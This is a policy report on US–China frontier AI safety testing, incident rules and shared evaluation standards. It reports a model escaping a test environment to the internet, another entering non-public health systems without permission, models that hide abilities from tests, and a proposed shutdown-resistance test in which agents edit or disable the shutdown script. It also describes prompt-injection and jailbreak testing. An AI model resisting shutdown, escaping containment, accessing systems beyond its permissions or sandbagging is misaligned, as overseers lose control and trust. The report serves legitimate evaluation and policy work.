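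California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The maximum fine is $1 million, a small sum for these companies. But the law also requires them to send California summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, whereas China's filing rules don't cover internal use. A developer that changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could not quietly take the document down, as DeepSeek did. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

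Neither state law sets the thresholds, so much depends on the developers' own policies. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company could not solve a collective problem alone. METR's policy director warned that giving up clear thresholds could let risk rise gradually without anyone calling a halt. By December 2025, eight of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had still not published the safety policies they had promised, and only three of the eight were Chinese.

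Chinese firms have a poor record of publishing safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) adds to SemiAnalysis's count by reporting that 813 of the 857 Chinese releases had no safety disclosure. SemiAnalysis did not count American releases, so its figures do not measure the gap between the two countries.

### Government testers and the White House accord

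CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that an executive order had told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks". It gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control.

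Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, also depends on developers' cooperation for early access. In 2024 it tested models before release jointly with CAISI's predecessor. Neither it nor CAISI can block a release, so a bad result has an effect only if the developer or another part of government acts on it.

CAISI's independence is in doubt. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to the Commerce Department that one CAISI head was ousted in April after four days and another resigned in July after three months. Khanna also asked why CAISI had reportedly been blocked from publishing some assessments. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. American officials cannot credibly present CAISI as free from politics, although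 China's arrangement is no more independent, since a CAC official chairs TC260.

Outside audits may soon reduce the reliance on developers' own tests. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the approach as self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

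### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, two months before GLM-5.3. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own cloud servers and finished its assessment in 22 days. It first reproduced some of Zhipu's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these success rates, in per cent:

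| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | Not given | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software engineering) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
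| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

In ExploitBench, a model gets a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test uses 41 flaws and awards points at 16 stages, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 earned about half as many points as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

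PortBench, a test that CAISI keeps secret, asks a model to rewrite software tools in another programming language. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on this test CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6. One secret test is not enough to tell whether Zhipu trained the model on material resembling the public tests or the model is just bad at this kind of task.

CAISI combines the results using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as:

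chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. In the May 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI then looks for an earlier American model of similar ability. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. This put it about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in hacking, where a delay matters most for security.

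#### Safeguards and hijacking

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking by having it work as an office agent and hiding malicious instructions in its emails, calendar and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. The model was less resistant than American closed models when software kept refining the attacks, but more resistant than the other open-weight models tested.

In CAISI's tests of cyber misuse, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it 10 ExploitBench tasks, it never refused to build an attack. With only 10 tasks, a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none (0.75^10). The result is still worrying, because a criminal has no reason to state a malicious purpose.

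GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this test is only weak evidence of how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

### Tests of other Chinese models

CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that they trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates", according to CAISI. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release.

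The finding on cost changed in May 2026, when CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, compared with about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. Much of the difference came from tests for which DeepSeek had not reported results. On a partly secret test of abstract reasoning, for example, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

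In July 2026 CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. CAISI has also published a notice on GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu has since released, according to NIST.

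### Whether the comparisons are fair

In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their companies' filters on and the Chinese models with no added filters. This is a reasonable comparison for someone choosing between OpenAI's service and a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2. It does not show how safe Zhipu's own service is, or which company's model is better trained to refuse. Guardrails made V4 Pro much harder to jailbreak in Concordia AI's tests, so filters could explain much of the gap that CAISI found. To compare the models themselves, CAISI would need to turn off the American models' filters, as it did when measuring capability.

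CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights but did not test a version with the refusals removed, so it acknowledges that its safeguard results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The eight-month and six-month figures also depend on which benchmarks CAISI includes. GLM-5.2 is level with the best American models in competition mathematics, where nearly every model now scores above 95%, but far behind them on PortBench.

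Independent researchers made a broader criticism of benchmarks in comments, hosted by Princeton University, on NIST's draft guidance for testers. They argue that accuracy is necessary but not enough, because benchmark scores can differ from how well agents perform in real use. For example, two agents could each finish 70% of jobs, but if one always fails on the same kind of job and the other fails at random, an employer could work around the first agent's failures much more easily.

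Some Chinese criticism of American assessments concerns motive rather than method. When 文化纵横, a Chinese journal, published a translation of the think-tank report *Red Lines* in September 2026, its editors warned readers that the report did not represent objective facts. They argued that claims about security threats are used to lobby for suppressing China. The same charge could be made against CAISI, though it was not the editors' target, because its official tasks include ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. CAISI has limited the problem by choosing its benchmarks in advance and publishing its settings, and Chinese researchers can repeat the public tests on the same weights.

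Khanna makes the opposite complaint. CAISI has stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration instructed it to study both in its AI plan. The reports are more useful as safety assessments without these results, but readers do not know whether CAISI still runs the tests.

No Chinese government body appears to have published a comparable report on a particular American model by early December 2026. The nearest equivalents are the broad comparisons by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which included American models. Part of the reason is that Chinese testers usually have to reach the best American models through an API with the filters on. CAISI can download the leading Chinese models, and it had versions of the American ones with their filters disabled.

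### TC260's guide to AI emergencies

In September 2025 TC260 issued a practice guide on emergencies in generative AI services, after a draft in December 2024. It sorts incidents into ten categories taken from a general cybersecurity standard and grades them at four levels of severity. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and hidden backdoors.

The guide follows the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor in a bank's chatbot, so that a secret phrase makes it reveal customers' data:

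- **Prevention and preparedness:** before the attack, the provider decides who can shut the chatbot down and stores a clean copy of the model.
- **Monitoring and early warning:** software checks prompts and answers in real time and notices account numbers in the answers.
- **Response and rescue:** staff grade the incident, take the chatbot offline and restore the clean copy.
- **Recovery and reconstruction:** the provider investigates how the attacker got in and how well its staff responded.

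The guide suits this kind of incident well. It would help much less with a model that hides its abilities during tests, because the monitoring software might not detect anything unusual in the model's answers.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The guide is voluntary, so binding deadlines have to come from other rules. The CAC's general measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines than the Western AI rules.

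| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CAC measures | Relatively serious cybersecurity incident at critical infrastructure | 1 hour |
| CAC measures | The same at most other network operators | 4 hours |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
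| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The main difference is who has to report. If a gang used a model to cut off a Chinese city's water, the water company would have an hour to report the attack. The model's developer probably would not have to report anything under the same measures, unless its own network was also affected. The EU Code and SB 53 put the duty on the developer, who is more likely to know whether other criminals are using the model in the same way. The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make developers less reluctant to report.

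A serious warning sign could fall outside all these rules. According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet in August 2026, during an outside researcher's test. The letter mentions no injury or disrupted service, so it is unclear whether anyone had to report the escape. CAISI has since published advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, but following it is also voluntary.

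### Frontier safety policies in China's emergency system

Zhang and colleagues argue that China could prepare for AI catastrophes through its existing emergency response system. In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. Two months later, Xi called for early warning and emergency response for AI.

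The paper proposes frontier safety policies for the first two phases, preparation and monitoring. A developer prepares by naming dangerous capabilities in advance and deciding what it will do if a model reaches them. It monitors by testing whether each model has reached them. The paper compares these policies to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes, which limit the harm.

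They find several gaps in the Chinese rules. Filing requires no test for catastrophic risks, and no rule obliges developers to set thresholds or plan what to do when a model passes them. Most duties begin only when a service is about to reach the public, so preparation during research and development is weak. China also has no agreed tests for dangerous capabilities and no dedicated channels for frontier developers to warn the government.

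Their main remedy is to add two conditions to filing. Along with its other documents, the provider would submit a safety policy that includes several thresholds above the model's current abilities. It would also run tests for dangerous capabilities, perhaps Shanghai AI Laboratory's, alongside the existing test of 31 risks. Regulators could set the thresholds or let developers set them, as California does.

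This proposal is practical because it builds on filing. It would combine the CAC's power to delay a launch with the frontier tests that Western developers run. But anything exempt from filing would also be exempt from these tests, and the CAC would need specialists to judge the results.

The comparison with natural disasters is weaker. Zhang and colleagues take the emergency plan as a sign that officials are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, but AI's inclusion in the plan shows only that officials expect AI emergencies of some kind. They also compare capability tests to the earthquake administration's monitoring. The state runs its own seismometers, whereas under a safety policy the developer runs the tests and loses money if the results are bad. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that self-assessment can lead to underreporting, and they see Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment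 as a reason to put safety policies into law.

For the later phases, they suggest that developers suspend access to a dangerous model, that cloud companies cut off the computing power a runaway model needs to spread, and that everyone involved rehearse past incidents. A developer cannot suspend copies that people have already downloaded. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so China has more to gain than most countries from acting in the first two phases.

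## Prospects for shared evaluation standards

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so good testing before release in one country protects people in others. Countries could share evaluation standards by using common terms or test methods, testing models jointly, or accepting each other's results. China and the United States already share some terms and methods. Their governments do not appear to have tested a frontier model together, and neither accepts the other's safety results.

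### Four kinds of sharing

| Kind | What exists | What the two sides must exchange | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common terms | Similar lists of frontier risks; international definitions of basic terms | Definitions and borderline examples | Almost nothing |
| Common test methods | Public benchmarks and testing software | Prompts, test environments, scoring rules | Questions that developers could train on; attack techniques |
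| Joint testing | Tests by other countries' AI safety institutes | Access to the model, logs, draft results | Weights, answers useful for copying a model, unpublished software flaws |
| Acceptance of results | Nothing for frontier safety | Evidence that the other side's testers are competent and honest | Details of models and safeguards in the test records |

Common terms are the easiest to agree on, but similar words can have different meanings. CAICT's "red lines" mostly concern content, while Shanghai AI Laboratory's concern frontier risks, so two testers could both report that a model crossed no red line after testing for different things. The US and Chinese governments also use different names for the technology, but this is harmless because everyone knows what both sides mean. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that Trump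 and Xi had agreed on "super intelligence". China's account of the same summit refers to AI.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Sharing software does not ensure a common method, because two laboratories running Inspect can give a model different tools or different numbers of attempts. Laboratories that share a test also have to prevent developers from training on it. One solution is to publish the method with a few practice questions and keep the other questions secret.

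Access to the model is usually the biggest worry in joint testing, but both sides can download an open-weight model. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing might reasonably ask for an American model to be included. Joint hacking tests also face a legal obstacle, because China bans sharing unpublished software flaws with foreign testers. Testers could avoid this by using only known flaws, as CAISI does in ExploitBench.

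The CAC is unlikely to accept foreign test results, such as a report from CAISI, any time soon, since China's filing rules do not require certificates even from CAICT, a Chinese institute. Regulators accept foreign laboratories' results for many electrical products, after an accreditation body has inspected each laboratory's staff, equipment and methods. Frontier AI does not yet have agreed tests for such inspectors to check.

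### The international channels

The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It launched in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. According to Singer and colleagues, its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under MIIT. Tsinghua is the central member, and the association lists its address and telephone number there. Its leading figures include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

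This structure let the government avoid choosing one institute over the others. The association's leaders say they have official support, a claim Singer and colleagues find credible, though the association's exact relationship with the government is unclear. The association can introduce a foreign institute to the right Chinese tester, but it probably cannot commit CAICT to running a test or the CAC to using the result.

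China was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The association's launch three months later showed that China was willing to discuss frontier risks outside the United Nations, its traditionally preferred venue. For now, China would probably find it easier to work with individual institutes than to join the network, since the United States is a founding member and might object.

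ISO and the IEC, two of the main international standards bodies, run a joint committee on AI. China and the United States both take part, with SAC representing China, and the committee has published definitions of basic AI terms. The committee is less suited to writing frontier tests because an international standard commonly takes about three years to develop. METR estimated that the length of tasks agents can complete was doubling every seven months. If that continued, it would grow about 35-fold in three years (2^(36/7)). The committee could more usefully standardise what a test report must contain.

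Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China wants it to help countries coordinate AI rules and technical standards. The organization could be useful to countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models but cannot test them. It is unlikely to lead to an agreement with Washington. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

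### The Singapore Consensus

In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which also had a third lead writer from Concordia AI, sets out the results.

Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese organisations. They include Yao, Xue and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Contributors came from CAICT, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office also contributed, but nobody from a US government body is listed. Everyone took part as an individual, so the document does not bind CAICT or any company.

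On evaluation, Casper and Mindermann warn that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on what a model might do, and that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability. They want testers to try deliberately retraining open-weight models for harm before release. They also recommend that each report document:

- the version of the system and the environment it ran in
- the task and the criteria for success
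- how the testers drew out the behaviour
- the assumptions that connect the behaviour to a real risk.

This could almost serve as a template for sharing results. The public summary of Concordia AI's shutdown test would not fit it, because the summary leaves out the prompts and the model's permissions.

For sensitive tests, the document suggests a "double-blind" arrangement, in which the tester cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see which tests the tester runs. Casper and Mindermann believe this kind of secure testing is possible, but much of the engineering remains to be done.

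The Singapore Consensus describes risk evaluation as an area of mutual interest and compares cooperation on it to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. The comparison is a little generous, because aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, whereas nobody has similar authority over both OpenAI and DeepSeek. The document is a research agenda and contains no agreed test or pass mark.

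### The China–US talks of 2026

The official talks carry more authority than the Singapore meeting but have produced less technical detail. At a summit in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). The two governments had held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but their dialogue in September 2026 was the first under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

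Xi visited Washington later that month. The two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with another exchange in November, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. This is the closest the talks have come to shared evaluation standards. China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing.

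The main AI result that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting was that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate November round of the AI dialogue or any exchange of test methods.

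EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns that one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

In an accident in June 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing internal training and evaluation entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. If a model entered a Chinese hospital's systems the same way, Beijing would need to learn quickly that nobody had ordered it. The governments could agree to report any model that escapes a test environment or enters someone else's system without permission, even if it does no damage. The rule would also cover Kimi K3's escape in August.

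### A common test of shutdown resistance

Shutdown resistance is a good candidate for a first common test. Chinese and American groups have already run versions of this test, and sharing its details would help an attacker very little.

Suppose CAICT and Britain's AI Security Institute give an agent a long office task in a sandbox. Halfway through, it receives one of four messages:

| Message | Failure | What a failure suggests |
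|---|---|---|
| A warning that the system will soon shut down | The agent blocks the shutdown | Eagerness to finish, or doubt about the message |
| A clear order to allow shutdown | The agent blocks the shutdown | Disobedience, or doubt about the sender |
| The same order with a valid signature | The agent blocks the shutdown | Disobedience that doubt about the sender cannot excuse |
| The same order with a false signature | The agent stops working | An attacker could switch the agent off |

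The laboratories would first have to agree on what counts as blocking a shutdown. A sensible rule is that the agent fails if it edits, disables or works around the shutdown script, but passes if it objects but still lets the script run. The laboratories would also have to give the agent the same tools, permissions and instructions.

Next, both laboratories would test the same open-weight model to see whether their results matched. If one found a failure rate of 2% and the other 4% in 100 runs each, the difference would be only two failures and could easily be chance. In 1,000 runs each, the same rates would mean 20 and 40 failures, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 100. The laboratories would then need to look for a difference in their set-ups.

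Models that recognise they are being tested are a bigger problem. The laboratories should report runs that show signs of this awareness separately and use many realistic variations of each task. They would share these variations with each other but not with developers. If the variations leaked, a developer could train its model to pass them, but the laboratories could write new ones with fairly little effort.

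The two countries would not have to agree on a pass mark. China could add one to the emergency shutdown requirements of its mandatory agent standard, and an American developer could set a different one in its safety policy. If either chose a maximum failure rate of 1%, about 300 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the model met it, at least under test conditions.

Casper and Mindermann list shutdown resistance as one of the warning signs that testers can now measure, but caution that such results do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. A common test for shutdown resistance would make results comparable across countries.

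### A test for biological weapons uplift

A common test for biological weapons uplift would be much harder to arrange. In the most direct studies, novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks in a laboratory. All of them can use the internet, and a randomly chosen group can also use the model.

Suppose 10 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 20 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate doubled, but with groups this small, the true gain could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 38 percentage points. A precise estimate would take hundreds of people and a lot of laboratory time.

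Written questions about the dangerous work are cheaper, but they are also hazardous. A good set of questions identifies the steps where amateurs usually fail, so an attacker could use it to decide what to study, and the answers would be even more useful. A rival government could also learn from the questions what another country's biodefence specialists know. If these questions leaked, writing new ones would not undo the harm.

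The countries could share the test's design but not its questions. Each would run its own study, then tell the other how many people took part, how it chose the tasks and whether the model exceeded an agreed level of uplift. But neither could be sure that the other's questions were as hard as its own.

A shared set of harmless questions could partly solve this problem. For example, both laboratories could test the same ten open-weight models on the same 50 questions about ordinary laboratory work. Using item response theory, as CAISI already does, each could estimate the models' abilities from the shared questions, then place its secret questions on the same difficulty scale. The laboratories could exchange the difficulty ratings without revealing the secret questions.

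This works only if a model's skill in ordinary biology reliably predicts its skill in the dangerous kind. A model whose developer had filtered weapons material out of its training data might do well on ordinary questions but badly on dangerous ones, so the laboratories would have to leave such models out when they compared the difficulty of their questions.

Another option is a double-blind test in a secure facility, perhaps in Singapore. The facility would have to hold both the model and the test questions, and neither government is likely to hand over its biological questions soon.

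Testers also have to be careful about how they share results, since a public ranking would help a terrorist choose which model to download. If a laboratory found that a model could seriously help a terrorist, it should privately warn the developer and the other government, ideally before the developer released the weights. The new incident channel could carry the warning.

### The arguments for and against cooperation

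The best argument for cooperation is that each country is exposed to risks from the other's models. A gang could use a Chinese model to attack a water company in either country. Americans therefore benefit if Chinese testers have good methods and use them before a model is released. CAISI already downloads and tests Chinese models without anyone's permission, as sceptics can point out, but it usually sees the weights only after release, when it is too late to withhold them.

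The similarity of the two countries' risk categories is a weaker argument for shared standards. China's filing test hardly covers most of the shared frontier risks, and a common list of risks would not change that. But the similarity makes talks easier to start, because senior Chinese experts and officials already accept that loss of control is a real concern.

The first objection is that some tests have military value. A hard hacking benchmark can help a developer train a model that is better at hacking, and the results show a rival how far a country has progressed. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials favour talks partly because they give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. This benefit may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to disclose less. Kyle Chan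 of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and the shutdown test would qualify.

Export controls are another obstacle. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect this to strain relations. The curbs are unlikely to prevent a shutdown test, which needs little computing power, but either government could suspend technical talks over an unrelated dispute.

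Accusations of theft could make joint tests of closed models especially difficult. MeriTalk reports that in July Bessent said the administration would investigate whether Chinese developers had stolen American models or trained on their answers, and raised the possibility of sanctions. American companies may therefore refuse to let Chinese testers question their best models. Limiting the number of questions should mostly address this concern, because copying a model's abilities generally takes far more answers than a few thousand test runs would provide.

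Each side may also suspect the other of hiding bad results. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) identifies mistrust as a major obstacle but cites experts who see room to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management. For open-weight models, each side can address this suspicion by publishing its test settings and letting the other repeat the test. For closed models, the other side would need access or a tester whom both governments trust.

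Finally, China has no single counterpart to CAISI. This matters most for getting test results accepted, since only the CAC could accept a foreign test in a filing, and it does not run the trade talks under which the September dialogue took place. For the other kinds of sharing, SAC can negotiate terms at ISO, and CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory can run a common test. The American side is not well organised either, since the Treasury Secretary speaks for the dialogue while CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and has had unstable leadership. Each government could start by naming one technical office and authorising it to answer the other government's questions about a test.
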